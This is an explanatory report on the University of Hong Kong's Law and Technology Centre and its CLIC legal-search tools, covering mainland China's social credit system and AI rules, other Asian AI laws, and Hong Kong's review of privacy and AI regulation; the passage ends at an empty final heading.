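# The HKU Law and Technology Centre and the regulation of AI in Hong Kong and Asia

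## What the Law and Technology Centre is and does

The Law and Technology Centre (法律與科技研究中心) is a research centre that the law faculty and computer science department of the University of Hong Kong (HKU) founded together in the early 2000s. It runs two free public services. The Hong Kong Legal Information Institute (HKLII) is an online database of the city's cases and legislation, and the Community Legal Information Centre (CLIC) is a website that explains Hong Kong law to people without legal training. The Centre's members study data-driven government, privacy, copyright and artificial intelligence. They write in their own names, so the views they express are theirs and not the Centre's.

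### Why Hong Kong has its own rules

Hong Kong is part of China but has a separate legal system. The Basic Law, its constitutional document since Britain handed it back in 1997, preserves the common law under the principle of "one country, two systems". Hong Kong is the only city in China that applies the common law (China Daily, 2025). Under the common law, decisions of higher courts bind lower courts in later cases, so the law on a given point is often a statute together with judges' interpretations of it. Mainland statutes do not apply in Hong Kong unless they are listed in Annex III of the Basic Law, which does not include the mainland's data protection and AI rules. Companies in Hong Kong and neighbouring Shenzhen can therefore be subject to different laws even when they use the same customer records in the same way.

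Hong Kong's personal data statute is the Personal Data (Privacy) Ordinance, or PDPO (an "ordinance" in Hong Kong is an act of the legislature). It rests on six principles. Anyone who holds personal data must collect it lawfully and fairly, and collect no more than the purpose needs; keep it accurate and not hold it indefinitely; use it only for the original purpose or a directly related one, unless the person consents; keep it secure; be open about their data policies; and let people see the records about them. An independent regulator, the Privacy Commissioner, enforces the ordinance.

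The Commissioner also publishes guidance. Unlike a statute, which the legislature passes and the courts apply, guidance is a regulator's advice and carries no penalty of its own. A firm that ignores the Commissioner's advice on AI does not break the law by doing so, but its use of people's data may still breach the PDPO. Much of the disagreement over AI in Hong Kong is about whether such advice is enough.

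### Origins, names and directors

HKLII came before the Centre. Greenleaf, Chung and colleagues, who built it, described its origins in mid-2002 in *The Hong Kong Legal Information Institute (HKLII)*. In July 2001 a co-director of the Australasian Legal Information Institute, a free law database in Sydney, came to HKU as a visiting professor. By September the Hong Kong judiciary and the Department of Justice had agreed to supply their judgments and legislation. The team built the first version on the Sydney servers and opened it to the public on 13 December 2001. Chief Justice Andrew Li formally launched it on 17 January 2002, the date given in HKU's *Launch of Hong Kong Legal Information Institute* (2002).

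Most of this law was already free online, on separate government and court websites. HKLII let a reader search roughly 12,000 judgments and all current ordinances at once, and go from any section of an ordinance to the cases that mention it. Its builders also wanted a source of legal information that neither the government nor a commercial publisher controlled.

HKU dates the Centre to 2001, as in *The Law and Technology Centre of The University of Hong Kong Launches* (2012), a press release about a legal website for young people. That date is hard to reconcile with the account by Greenleaf and colleagues, who wrote that the two departments had decided on a joint centre as a result of working together on HKLII. When they wrote, both faculties had approved the plan but the University Senate had not, so formal approval cannot have come before the middle of 2002. HKU may be counting from the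 year the collaboration began.

The new unit was first called the China Information Technology and Law Centre. HKU was still using that name on 6 May 2005, when it announced the opening of CLIC in *Community Legal Information Centre (CLIC) Website* (2005). The government had commissioned CLIC as a companion to HKLII for the general public. HKU's 2012 release puts CLIC's launch in 2007, but the 2005 announcement is better evidence because it dates from the day itself. The present name was in use by March 2012. The university's list of official terminology, *Other Departments, Centres, Units and School*, includes the old English name and two earlier Chinese ones but gives no dates, so the change can only be placed between May 2005 and March 2012.

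In March 2012 the co-directors of the HKU Law and Technology Centre were Kevin Pun, a computer scientist, and Anne Cheung, a legal scholar. Felix Chan of the law faculty and Benjamin Kao of computer science held the same posts at another time, probably later; the centre names them on an undated page about itself. Reynold Cheng, also a computer scientist, was deputy director in June 2023. HKU's *Media Contact Directory* lists Benjamin Chen, an associate professor of law, as director in an entry dated 2 February 2026, and the centre's *Administrative Team* page lists Taorui Guan and Adrian Kuenzler as his deputies. The staff lists give no start dates, so it is unclear when Chen took over or whether someone else held the post shortly before him. Law and computer science each had a co-director in the early arrangement, but all three current leaders hold posts in the law faculty.

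### How the AI tools on CLIC work

The Centre has also built legal software. In 2021 a team under Kao and Cheung released the first stage of "HKU AI Lawyer", a program that predicts sentences for drug trafficking, according to HKU School of Computing and Data Science's *Launching of HKU AI Lawyer by HKU Law and Technology Centre* (2021). The public tool on CLIC only helps people find the right page.

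CLIC has about 2,200 pages in plain language, but a reader has to know that a quarrel over an online post is a matter of "defamation" before looking under that heading. *Bringing Legal Knowledge to the Public by Constructing a Legal Question Bank* (Yuan, Kao and colleagues, 2023) proposed a large store of ready-made questions, each linked to the paragraphs of a CLIC page that answer it. The user describes a situation, and the software offers questions that might express it in legal terms.

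GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, wrote most of the questions. The team's program fed it one section of a CLIC page with the paragraphs numbered, and asked for the ten most frequently asked questions about paragraph 1. It then sent the same section again and asked about paragraph 2, and so on down the page. To weed out repeats, a second model turned every question into a vector, a long list of numbers that stands for its meaning. The program compared vectors by cosine similarity, which is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths:

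cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

A value of 1 means that the two vectors point the same way. The program grouped questions with a similarity of 0.95 or more and kept one from each group.

To test the method, the team took 100 CLIC pages on five topics, including tenancy, defamation and personal data. The team hired people with legal training to write as many questions as they could about those pages, and then to check every question GPT-3 produced. The work took about 400 hours. The team also tried two simpler ways of prompting the model.

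| Who or what wrote the questions | Questions | Share the page could answer | Share of paragraphs covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, given a whole section | 1,362 | 50% | 52.1% |
| GPT-3, given one paragraph alone | 5,089 | 41% | 70.5% |
| GPT-3, given a section and pointed to one paragraph | 4,979 | 68% | 93.0% |
| People with legal training | 2,686 | not measured | 98.0% |

Context improved GPT-3's questions. Given only a paragraph about repairs, it produced general questions about tenancy that the page does not cover. Even with the best method, the page could not answer about a third of the questions, so a person still had to check them, though checking a question is much quicker than writing one. However, 69 of the unanswerable questions were good ones that exposed gaps in 37 of the 100 pages, such as what a landlord can do when a tenant refuses to let buyers view the flat.

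These figures describe a model that is now several generations old, and they measure only the question bank. Finding the right page depends on the second part of the system, the CLIC Recommender, or CRec. In the 2023 design, the user describes a situation and doesn't have to ask a question. The team's example was a person planning to upload a cover song with mocking lyrics. CRec turns the description into a vector and compares it with the vector of each answer in the bank. Where several questions share an answer, it keeps the one whose wording is closest to the user's. It then shows the ten best matches, with links to the CLIC pages. The design's main virtue is probably that no step composes legal advice. The user reads CLIC's own text, so the typical error is an irrelevant page, whereas a chatbot might invent a rule.

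Yuan, Kao and Wu (2025), in *QBR*, tested a later version that compares the user's text with each question and its answer together, then uses a retrained language model to choose the passage within the page. On 1,000 test queries, it ranked the right page first 54% of the time and in the top five 80.5% of the time, compared with 25.4% and 50.9% for a standard keyword search. Given the right page, it chose the right passage in 83.7% of cases, compared with 50% for the same model without retraining.

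The recommender's gain over keyword search is large, but ChatGPT wrote the test queries from questions in the bank, and the team drew them from the same pool as some of the training examples. People in trouble write less tidily and may leave out the key fact. The evidence from real users is more anecdotal than quantitative. In one exercise, the researchers gave participants, some of them charity workers, an invented case of domestic violence. Many searched for "protection order" instead of the correct term, "injunction order". Their keyword searches failed, but the recommender took them to useful pages.

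CRec is now a regular part of the site. CLIC announced its official launch after a trial period, and warns users that nothing on the site counts as legal advice. In April 2025 the Centre announced a HK$3.2 million grant to turn CRec into a conversational assistant that would ask follow-up questions, explain legal concepts and refer people to social services (HKU School of Computing and Data Science, *Law and Technology Centre Receives HK$3.2 Million Grant from WYNG Foundation*, 2025). An assistant that explains the law in its own words is somewhat less safe than one that points users to a page, and the tests so far provide little evidence of how well it would explain the law.

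### Teaching and events

The Centre's talks cover a wide range of subjects. One in May 2025 was about interview evidence from Shanghai on the social credit system, the mainland's official records, blacklists and rewards meant to make people and firms obey laws and keep promises. Two events in the summer of 2026 were about how AI affects the training of lawyers. On 15 July William Hubbard, deputy dean of the University of Chicago's law school, argued that the profession worries too much about invented citations and lost jobs. In his abstract for the HKU Law and Technology Centre's *AI In Legal Education*, he wrote that the greater danger is that quick answers spare students the effort through which they develop judgment. He rejected simple bans and, according to HKU Law's *AI in Legal Education* (2026), favoured teaching that discourages overreliance and shows students how to use AI well.

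A month later, on 15 August, the Centre and Casebyte held a free forum for students and young lawyers. HKU Law's *AI for Young Lawyers* (2026) records what teachers at the forum had seen in their own classes. Jiangyu Wang of City University of Hong Kong had moved away from conventional written assignments and was testing students through role-play and debate, because AI can now produce legal analysis worth a B or even an A. Stuart Hargreaves of the Chinese University of Hong Kong had built a chatbot for his course. About a third of the class used it, some for summaries and some for long discussions of legal concepts, and he concluded that AI makes the differences between students clearer. Chen advised treating AI "like a gym spotter". These accounts are consistent with Hubbard's worry, but they come from particular classrooms and don't prove it.

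The Centre also awards a certificate in AI and digital law to undergraduate law students. Under the 2026–27 rules in the Centre's *Certificate in AI and Digital Law*, candidates need a grade average of 3.5 across three courses from a set list and must write an essay of about 8,000 words. Four students have received the certificate since 2025. The Centre also runs a residence programme for visiting scholars from any jurisdiction and career stage. Many of the 46 people the Centre lists hold posts abroad, including at ETH Zurich, New York University and the University of Ottawa, which is another reason not to treat a member's view as the Centre's.

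### Two edited books

Anne Cheung of HKU and the Swiss lawyer Rolf Weber edited *Privacy and Legal Issues in Cloud Computing* (2015). The book is about how to protect personal data once its owner has handed it to a provider whose servers may be in several countries. Its contributors, from law and computer science, take a comparative approach and treat jurisdiction, security and ownership as separate problems, since one country's privacy statute cannot settle them all. Cheung later researched social credit, according to her profile by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body.

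Anupam Chander, of Georgetown University, and Haochen Sun, a law professor at HKU, edited *Data Sovereignty* (2023), a book on how far a state should control the data and networks within its reach. Chander and Sun argue that a government needs such control to protect its citizens from foreign companies and states, but can use the same powers to watch and silence those citizens, so the powers need checks from the start.

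### Other HKU units with similar work

Sun's other appearances show how easy it is to confuse HKU's units. He spoke at a December 2023 conference on China's data and generative AI rules, alongside speakers from Tencent and the law firm Fangda Partners, according to the programme from HKU Law (2023). The Philip K.H. Wong Centre for Chinese Law, a separate research centre that dates from 2009, hosted the conference. The Centre for Interdisciplinary Legal Studies, which the encyclopedia article *University of Hong Kong Faculty of Law* dates to 2023, is also separate from the Law and Technology Centre. The Programme on Artificial Intelligence and the Law is separate too, although much of what the Law and Technology Centre's members write would fit that title.

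LITE Lab is the easiest to mistake for the Centre, because the law faculty runs it with the same computer science department. It is a teaching programme in which students build prototypes for charities and companies. Artificial Lawyer's *Meet LITE Lab* (2019) introduced it as a course in law, innovation, technology and entrepreneurship. Its founding executive director, Brian Tang, joined the Department of Justice's consultation group on legal technology in January 2025, according to HKU Law's *LITE Lab@HKU and Brian Tang's work on LawTech and education in 2025* (2026). In November 2025, a LITE Lab team won a student contest with a chatbot on migrant workers' rights. The Centre reported the win on its website, but the students built the chatbot.

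## Social credit and algorithm rules in mainland China

Mainland China's social credit system began in the early 2000s as a plan to reduce loan defaults. In 2014 the State Council, the central government's cabinet, published an outline that extended it beyond finance to tax, food safety, court judgments and professional conduct. Mapping China's *The Social Credit System* (2019) points out that social credit is a record of how trustworthy a person or organisation is, and need not be a number, though foreign commentary often describes it as a single score that the state gives every citizen. The serious dispute is about how the state uses the records and how it could use them later.

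### How an unpaid judgment leads to a travel ban

The system has two main branches. The People's Bank of China runs a credit-reporting service that covers loans, much like those in other countries. The National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, oversees a separate platform that pools official findings of misconduct. The blacklists belong to this second branch. Cheung and Chen's *From Datafication to Data State* describes how a blacklist entry spreads from one agency to the rest.

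If a shopkeeper loses a lawsuit over a loan and the court decides that he is refusing to pay, it adds him to a national list of "trust-breaking" debtors and can post his name and identity number on a public website. It also sends the entry to other authorities. Every citizen's social credit code is their identity card number, so these authorities can use computers to match the list against their own records.

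A 2016 agreement between the Supreme People's Court and more than forty other state and Party bodies bars the shopkeeper from flying, taking high-speed trains or joining the civil service, and bars his children from attending expensive private schools. The bodies that impose these restrictions don't re-examine his case, because the rules require them to accept the court's entry. Chen and Cheung report in *The Transparent Self under Big Data Profiling* that the flight ban had blocked about 5 million ticket purchases by August 2016.

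Government agencies can also blacklist people without a trial. A tax office, for example, can list someone for a serious violation, and other agencies then add their own penalties. By October 2020 national authorities had issued more than fifty agreements on these joint penalties, each for a sector such as tourism or environmental protection. People can apply to come off a list through "credit repair", which means correcting the misconduct or, under some rules, doing charity work.

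### What Cheung and Chen object to

Anne Cheung, a former co-director of the Centre, wrote both articles with Yongxi Chen, then her colleague in HKU's law faculty. The Centre lists the articles among its members' research.

Their first objection is that the label "trust-breaking" omits context. A debtor who hides money and a debtor ruined by illness can look the same to an agency that sees only the list. (The Supreme People's Court's rules target people who can pay but refuse, so this objection depends partly on how carefully courts apply them.) The label also covers conduct that has little to do with trust, such as breaches of fire safety rules.

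Cheung and Chen also argue that the penalties are disproportionate by design. The high-speed rail ban applies both to people who defy court orders and to people caught smoking on trains. Someone who lies about being a blood relative of their spouse when registering a marriage can lose access to a customs scheme for trusted traders, although the lie isn't evidence of how they handle imports. Unlike penalties in ordinary law, these further penalties depend on the label rather than the offence, and agencies with no authority over the original offence impose them. Cheung and Chen therefore doubt that telling officials to be proportionate will solve the problem.

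Cheung and Chen define a "data state" as one that uses data to monitor, evaluate and control people so comprehensively that they have little room to defend their autonomy. In such a state, a person's official profile, or "data self", determines how the authorities treat them. Cheung and Chen say China could become a data state if the government fully joined up credit rating, law enforcement and the promotion of official values, and connected them to its other surveillance programmes. They don't say it had already become one by 2020, when their study ends.

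Could privacy law prevent this? Such law usually gives people control in three ways: an organisation asks for consent, uses the data only for the purpose it stated, and lets people see and correct their records. Chen and Cheung compared these principles with local social credit rules made from 2014 onwards, and found that each broke down:

- **Consent.** Government agencies did not need it to collect records or share them with one another. Private companies did, but Sesame Credit, a scoring service from the Alibaba group, could show new subscribers a score as soon as they accepted its terms. The authors infer that it had probably processed their data beforehand.
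- **Purpose.** The system exists so that one agency can use what another has collected, which is what a purpose limit is supposed to prevent.
- **Access and correction.** Many local rules mentioned these rights, but people could enforce them in court only where a local legislature had passed a regulation. The authors found three such places: Shaanxi province and the cities of Wuxi and Taizhou.

Even a legal right could go unenforced. A teacher dismissed in 1983 used the national freedom of information rules to ask for his personnel file. In 2011 a court in Rugao refused his request, citing an older rule that nobody may consult their own file. Chen and Cheung think the court misapplied the law, since the newer and higher-ranking rule should have prevailed. They fear that the same habit of secrecy could affect social credit records.

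Part of this analysis is out of date because China has had a general data protection statute, the Personal Information Protection Law, since 2021. It applies to social credit data, as the University of Cologne's *Social Credit System* notes, and gives people the right to see and correct their data. But it also lets state bodies process data without consent when their legal duties require it, so the objection about consent still holds. A better remedy would probably be to limit which agencies may punish which conduct, which is a matter more for administrative law than for privacy law.

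### The case that the system is smaller than it looks

Jeremy Daum and Jamie Horsley, two American specialists in Chinese law, see social credit mainly as a collection of administrative records under many separate regulations. On this view, blacklists enforce existing laws, and the courts had good reason to want one because debtors in China had evaded judgments for decades. Even Cheung and Chen accept that publishing debtors' names helped greatly.

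Much of the evidence for this view comes from Cheung and Chen's own work. Shanghai's published catalogue for its credit records had more than 1,200 items, about 1,000 of which concerned businesses. By May 2019, at least 21 cities had schemes for scoring residents. The schemes varied widely, but most offered small benefits for high scores and rarely specified punishments for low ones. Only the financial branch of the social credit system used big data analysis, and only to a limited extent. The introduction to *Automating Governance in China* places some social credit functions among the least technological forms of automated government because they rely on ordinary bureaucratic data entry.

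The two sides therefore agree on most of the facts, including that there is no single national score and that the technology is fairly simple. But these facts answer only part of Cheung and Chen's case. The shopkeeper's travel ban requires only a shared list and a rule that other agencies must act on it, not a score or artificial intelligence. The system also covers more than court debts, since 45 of the 51 national agreements that Cheung and Chen counted enforce the decisions of administrative agencies. Their prediction of a data state is more speculative. It depends on more integration than the system had reached, and the variety of local schemes is some evidence against it.

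### What the interviews and surveys found

Zhenbin Zuo of the University of Essex, who is not a Centre member, presented interview evidence at the Centre in May 2025. *Automated law enforcement* (Zuo, 2024) draws on interviews from April 2021 with Shanghai officials, judges and company employees who supervised or operated the social credit system in their daily work. Zuo found that the system is low-tech and largely does without machine learning. He also reports that poor credit scores generally cannot lead to blacklisting, except in some local experiments that the central government has tried to curb.

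That supports the sceptics. But Zuo also found that automation let the authorities enforce the law on a much larger scale while making enforcement rigid and creating perverse incentives, which could produce what he calls "institutional overload". He considers a blacklisted single mother who needs to fly to a child in hospital, and concludes that automated enforcement works at scale only if people keep adjusting it to the law and to circumstances. This is close to Cheung and Chen's complaint about lost context, although Zuo doesn't make an overall moral judgment. The interviews are good evidence of how the system runs in one wealthy city, but weaker evidence of its harm, because the interviewees run the lists and are not on them.

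Genia Kostka, a political scientist at the Free University of Berlin, surveyed about 2,200 internet users across China on social credit systems in early 2018. Roughly 80% approved of the systems and 19% were neutral, according to *China's social credit systems are highly popular*, an article from MERICS, a German research institute on China. Richer, better-educated and urban respondents were the most favourable, although they might be expected to worry most about privacy.

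More than 80% of respondents to Kostka's online survey used a commercial scheme, most often Sesame Credit. Only 7% knew that they were part of a government pilot, although 43% lived in a place with one. Many respondents who expressed approval were therefore probably thinking of an app that waives deposits for good customers rather than a court blacklist. The survey also missed people without internet access, and respondents in China may be wary of criticising a government programme. Kostka cautioned that official media and the lack of open debate may inflate approval, and that harsher penalties could reduce it.

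Kostka, Xu Xu and Xun Cao later tested how information affects support in an experiment with 750 college students in three regions, reported in *Information Control and Public Support for Social Credit Systems in China* (2022). Students who learned about the system's potential for repression supported it significantly less. Students aren't typical of the population, but the result suggests that the 80% figure partly reflects what people had not been told. Chuncheng Liu found that Communist Party members were less likely than others to support social credit surveillance, perhaps because they face extra scrutiny and lack the power to avoid it, according to *Who Supports Social Credit Systems in China?*, a summary from the Stanford research centre SCCEI.

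### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

The government has accepted some of the criticism. In December 2020 it told agencies not to punish minor faults harshly. In March 2025 the Party and State Council leadership issued 23 measures on social credit, repeating that penalties need a legal basis and must fit the misconduct. New rules on credit repair, in force since 1 April 2026, divide misconduct into minor, general and serious. Agencies should not normally publish minor entries. General entries stay public for three months to a year, and serious ones for one to three years. The early local rules that Chen and Cheung studied typically allowed publication for five years.

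These reforms make the system less harsh, and they don't suggest that the government is rushing to score every citizen. However, they also make the system more uniform across the country, and one agency's finding can still lead to a penalty from another. After the reforms, Cheung and Chen's argument about proportionality is more convincing than their prediction.

### What an AI provider must do

The second dispute is about whom the mainland's AI rules serve. The mainland has no single AI statute. The research office of the Hong Kong Legislative Council (2025) described its approach as targeted and progressive, with new measures introduced as each concern becomes a priority. Four sets of rules matter most, and the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, leads their enforcement.

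| Subject | In force from | Main duties of a provider |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | March 2022 | Tell users that an algorithm chooses what they see; let them switch off personalisation; don't use their habits to charge them unfair prices; promote "mainstream values" |
| Deep synthesis (software that creates or alters images, voices and text) | January 2023 | Check users' real identities; label content that could mislead; prompt users to get consent before altering someone's face or voice |
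| Generative AI offered to the public | August 2023 | Use lawful training data; protect what users type in; prevent illegal content; uphold "core socialist values" |
| Labels for AI-generated content | September 2025 | Add a label people can notice and a hidden one in the file's data; platforms must check for the hidden label |

A company that wants to launch a public chatbot must check where its training data came from, and get consent for any personal data in it unless the law provides another basis. If the service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, the company must also pass a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the regulator. It must label the chatbot's output. If the chatbot produces illegal content, the company must stop it, correct the model and report the matter. A company that builds a model only for its own research is exempt from the generative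 AI rules.

An amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, covers AI for the first time. Its provisions include support for research and computing power, as well as ethics and risk monitoring. In December 2025, the regulator published draft rules for chatbots that imitate human personalities, including protections against emotional dependence.

### Companies, users or the state?

Each reading of these rules has some support in the text. The option to switch off personalisation and the ban on unfair pricing protect users, and the 2022 rules also cover delivery workers whose orders an algorithm assigns. The rules also impose costs on every provider. But a service needs a security assessment if it can influence public opinion, regardless of how badly it could hurt a user. This test is better suited to a discussion app that spreads political criticism than to a medical chatbot that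 gives dangerous advice. The programme for HKU Law's *Regulating Generative Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2023) likewise put content moderation at the centre of China's response to generative AI.

The conference's chair, Angela Zhang, then directed HKU's Philip K. H. Wong Centre for Chinese Law and has since moved to the University of Southern California. She gives a different account in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that the rules look strict but offer the public little protection and mainly signal official support for the industry. In her view, lenient regulation may give Chinese companies a short-term advantage, but it also raises the risk of accidents that regulators are slow to prevent.

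The drafting history supports her argument. The first version of the generative AI measures, in April 2023, required generated content to be true and accurate. The final version asked providers to take effective steps to improve accuracy, and added the exemption for research. The maximum fine under the 2022 algorithm rules is 100,000 yuan (about US$14,000), which is trivial for a large platform. But the state can be lenient about accuracy and still be strict about politics, and a regulator that can suspend a service doesn't need large fines. The most plausible reading is that the state puts control over public information first and leaves companies considerable freedom elsewhere. The rules include protections for users, but their effect depends on enforcement.

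Members of the HKU Law and Technology Centre have written much less about mainland China's algorithm rules than about social credit. The Centre's research list from November 2023 to the end of 2025 includes no title that mentions these rules. The closest HKU work is a 2025 article by Wayne Wei Wang, who did doctoral research at the university, and four co-authors. The article, whose abstract is on HKU Law's research blog, finds a tension between central control and separate rules for each sector. It recommends legislating in phases, with local trials before national standards.

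### South Korea, Japan, Vietnam and Singapore

Other Asian governments have chosen general AI statutes, which differ greatly in strength. South Korea's took effect on 22 January 2026. Companies must tell people when they are dealing with generative AI, and must manage risks and provide human oversight where AI affects matters such as health care, hiring or loans. Fines go up to 30 million won (about US$20,000), but the government promised not to impose any for at least a year.

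Vietnam's law took effect on 1 March 2026. It sorts systems into high, medium and low risk and requires an assessment of high-risk systems before use. Systems already on the market have until March 2027 to comply, or until September 2027 in health care, education and finance.

Three months before Japan passed its AI law in May 2025, the Hong Kong Legislative Council's researchers grouped it with Singapore as a country that preferred voluntary self-regulation. That still largely fits. Under the Japanese law, companies should cooperate with government policy, and the government can investigate abuses and give advice, but there are no fines. Singapore has no general AI statute. It publishes detailed frameworks, including one in January 2026 for AI agents that act on a user's behalf, and relies on binding laws for particular problems such as misuse of personal data and deepfakes of election candidates.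 Companies that ignore the general AI rules in Japan or Singapore risk their reputations more than a penalty, while ignoring those in South Korea or Vietnam can be illegal.

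## Whether Hong Kong needs new law on AI, personal data and copyright

Hong Kong has no statute on artificial intelligence. For years officials answered calls for one by publishing guidance and pointing out that the city's ordinary laws already apply to AI. In 2026 the government began reviewing its ordinances to see whether this approach is still enough.

### Guidance, amendments or an AI statute

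The Hong Kong Government's *Enhancement of the Copyright Ordinance regarding Protection for Artificial Intelligence Technology Development* (2025), a paper for legislators, defended the existing law. It argued that broadly worded ordinances can cover new technology, that courts should decide liability on the facts of each case, and that non-binding guidelines are easier to revise than a statute. A chamber of commerce added that the common law would gradually develop principles for AI.

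The common law needs cases to do that, and Hong Kong has had few. The law firm HSF Kramer describes a 2014 dispute as still a rare example. Albert Yeung sued Google because its autocomplete suggestions linked his name to crime. The court let the claim proceed because Google was arguably a publisher of the suggestions, but no reported appeal has settled the matter.

Paul Lam, the Secretary for Justice, prefers new laws aimed at particular harms. In June 2026 he said the government might need to legislate against uses such as deepfake fraud, while guidance or public education could deal with other problems, according to 香港中通社's *香港律政司研立法規管人工智能* (2026). Ada Chung, the Privacy Commissioner, likewise wants to amend the PDPO. This approach is attractive because each amendment can address a known problem without putting new duties on every harmless use of AI.

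Others want a dedicated AI statute. Researchers at the Hong Kong Legislative Council cited Eunice Yung, then a legislator, among those who think existing laws do not protect the public enough. The best argument for a statute is that some problems fall under many ordinances. A recruitment program trained on past hiring may learn that men usually hold a certain job and then score women lower. The employer may not know why the program did so, and the researchers warned that anti-discrimination law may be inadequate to deal with such bias. A single statute could require checks on every high-risk system before anyone has to prove harm in court. In November 2024 the legislature passed a motion asking the government to study whether an AI-related legal framework is feasible.

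### What happens when a firm gives customer records to an AI system

A Hong Kong retailer might want an outside AI service to predict which members of its loyalty scheme will stop buying. Under the PDPO, it must first check whether prediction is part of the purpose for which it collected the records, or directly related to that purpose. If not, it needs each customer's express and voluntary consent. The same rule applies to personal data that a firm finds in public, such as a photograph on an open website.

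The PDPO's other principles, such as accuracy and security, also apply. When the retailer sends the records to the AI provider, it must require the provider, by contract or other means, to protect them and not keep them too long. The retailer remains responsible if the provider fails to do so.

These duties are substantial, but the means of enforcing them are weak. Breaking one of the PDPO's six principles is not in itself an offence. The Commissioner can order a firm to remedy the breach, and the firm commits an offence if it disobeys. The maximum penalty on a first conviction is HK$50,000 (about US$6,400) and two years in prison.

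The government proposed several amendments on 30 November 2026:

| Matter | Law in early December 2026 | Proposed change |
|---|---|---|
| Data breaches | Notification is voluntary | Firms and their contractors must tell the Commissioner within a set time, and tell the people affected |
| Outside data processors, such as the AI provider | The Commissioner regulates them only indirectly, through the firm that hires them | The Commissioner could investigate them, issue orders to them and fine them |
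| Fines | The Commissioner cannot impose administrative fines | The Commissioner could impose them, and the government would review criminal fines |
| Retention | Firms must not keep data longer than necessary | Firms must also adopt a policy on time limits |
| Transfers abroad | Section 33, which would restrict them, has never come into force | None announced |
| Automated decisions | No specific right to have a human review them | None announced |

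Section 33 was enacted in 1995 but has not come into force. Until it does, the retailer can use a provider with servers abroad as long as it follows the general principles. The Commissioner published model contract clauses for such transfers in 2022, but they are voluntary.

### Why privacy reform returned

Most of the November proposals are old. The government consulted on mandatory breach notification in January 2020, but the 2021 amendment dealt only with doxxing, the publication of someone's personal details to harm them. In 2024 the government shelved the wider reform because it might hurt business. Erick Tsang, the minister responsible, suggested a "piecemeal approach" that would begin with minor improvements and spare small firms, the South China Morning Post reported. Chung revived the plan in February 2026.

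A wave of hacking then made the issue urgent. Chung's office received 246 breach notifications in 2025 and 339 in 2026 up to 29 November, according to 李 (2026), in *香港连续发生数十起黑客攻击致用户资料外泄事件，特区政府拟设强制通报及罚款机制*. Hackers caused 165 of the 2026 breaches, 77 of them since the start of October. Sun Dong, the technology secretary, said that attackers with AI agents could now enter a network in under half an hour, rather than the weeks or months it used to take. Notification is voluntary, so the figures omit unreported breaches, and some of the increase may reflect greater willingness to report.

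Officials will consult a Legislative Council panel on 21 December, according to the government news service's *18項強化網絡安全措施陸續推出* (香港政府新聞網, 2026). They have not yet given a deadline for notification or the size of the fines. The legislator Johnny Ng has proposed a 72-hour limit and graded penalties, according to *吳傑莊倡強制通報資料外洩限72小時* (陳, 2026). Graded penalties would partly meet the 2024 objection, since a small shop need not face the same fine as an airline. The case for notification itself is strong, because people can't guard against fraud if they don't know someone has their details.

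However, the amendments mainly concern lost data. They would do little for a customer whose records are safe but whom an AI system has judged wrongly. Anne Cheung and Yongxi Chen found in their work on social credit in the mainland that rights to consent and correction gave people little protection once an official label determined how other agencies treated them. A bank's AI score could raise a similar problem, because a customer may correct an address or a salary and still have no way to challenge what the system infers from them. Their argument, applied to Hong Kong, would support a right to contest important automated decisions, which the proposals don't include.

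### The Privacy Commissioner's advice on AI

For now, the Commissioner deals with automated decisions through guidance. Her office's first AI guidance, in August 2021, recommended principles such as accountability, fairness and human oversight. The Model Personal Data Protection Framework of June 2024 is more practical and is mainly for organisations that buy AI systems. It covers four tasks: deciding who is responsible for AI, assessing risk, preparing and managing the system, and communicating with the people it affects.

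The risk assessment determines how closely a person should supervise the system. An organisation considers how much personal data the system uses, how sensitive the data is, and how likely and serious any harm would be. The system can decide without human intervention if the risk is low, but a person should keep control of each decision if the risk is high. Between these levels, a person can watch the system and step in when necessary. A shop might let software choose which shoes to advertise, but a bank that uses AI to assess a loan application should leave the decision to an employee.

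This is a sensible use of limited staff time, but the organisation rates its own risk and has a reason to rate it low, because supervision costs money. An employee who approves whatever the system recommends would also formally satisfy the advice while adding little protection.

The Commissioner's checklist of March 2025 advises employers to write a policy on how staff use generative AI at work. The policy should state which tools staff may use and for what purposes, what information they may enter, and how they may store and use the output. It should also require staff to check the output for errors and bias, and set out the consequences of breaking the policy. Such a policy could stop an employee from pasting a customer's medical history into a public chatbot, which a contract with an approved AI provider would not prevent.

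In February 2025 the Commissioner began checks on 60 organisations, and in May she reported no breach of the PDPO. Of the 60, 48 used AI in their daily work, and 24 of those collected or used personal data through it. The result is encouraging, but it covers only 24 organisations that use personal data in AI systems. It also doesn't show that the PDPO is strict enough, since a firm can comply fully with a law that has gaps. The Commissioner's office carries out about 400 compliance checks of all kinds a year, according to PCPD's *Reporting to Legislative Council* (2026), so it can inspect only a small share of the city's firms.

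The guidance has at least kept up with the technology. In February 2026 the office joined 60 other data protection authorities in a statement on AI-generated images of real people. On 16 March it issued an alert about OpenClaw and other AI agents, which tend to pose greater privacy risks than ordinary chatbots. No legislature could have acted so quickly, and that speed is the best argument for keeping guidance even if the law changes.

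### The government's review of 2026

A working group led by the Department of Justice started examining existing law in March 2026. In April Sun Dong said the review would consider dedicated AI laws (Li, 2026, *Hong Kong exploring specific AI legislation in legal-framework review*). By early November government departments had completed a first review of more than 600 ordinances.

The Chief Executive's Policy Address of 16 September, his annual statement of government plans, contained a seven-part strategy on AI risk. 香港政府新聞網's *人工智能發展與治理並重* (2026) describes the three parts in which the Department of Justice has a main role. The Law Reform Commission is studying crimes that involve AI, including deepfake pornography and online fraud, and will consult the public. A special group will study the risks that children face on social media and in conversations with AI. The working group will examine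 who should pay when an AI product causes an accident, and whether that needs new legislation. The government also plans to require companies that sell it AI products to declare that they meet its requirements.

On 2 December Lam said that the government was considering new or amended legislation on AI, according to 东方财富网's *港府：正考虑完善AI相关法律法规 已初步检视超600条现行法例* (2026). This goes further than in early 2025, when officials said they would monitor developments elsewhere, but it doesn't commit the government to a general AI statute. The choice of three subjects for closer study suggests separate amendments.

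That is probably the right order. Deepfake fraud and a delivery robot that hits a pedestrian raise different legal questions, and a general statute would still need separate rules for each. The case for such a statute is stronger for opaque decisions about jobs, loans and public services, where similar problems arise under many ordinances. None of the three subjects covers those decisions directly, and that case will remain if the review leaves them to voluntary guidance.

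### Competition rules for each sector, firm and algorithm

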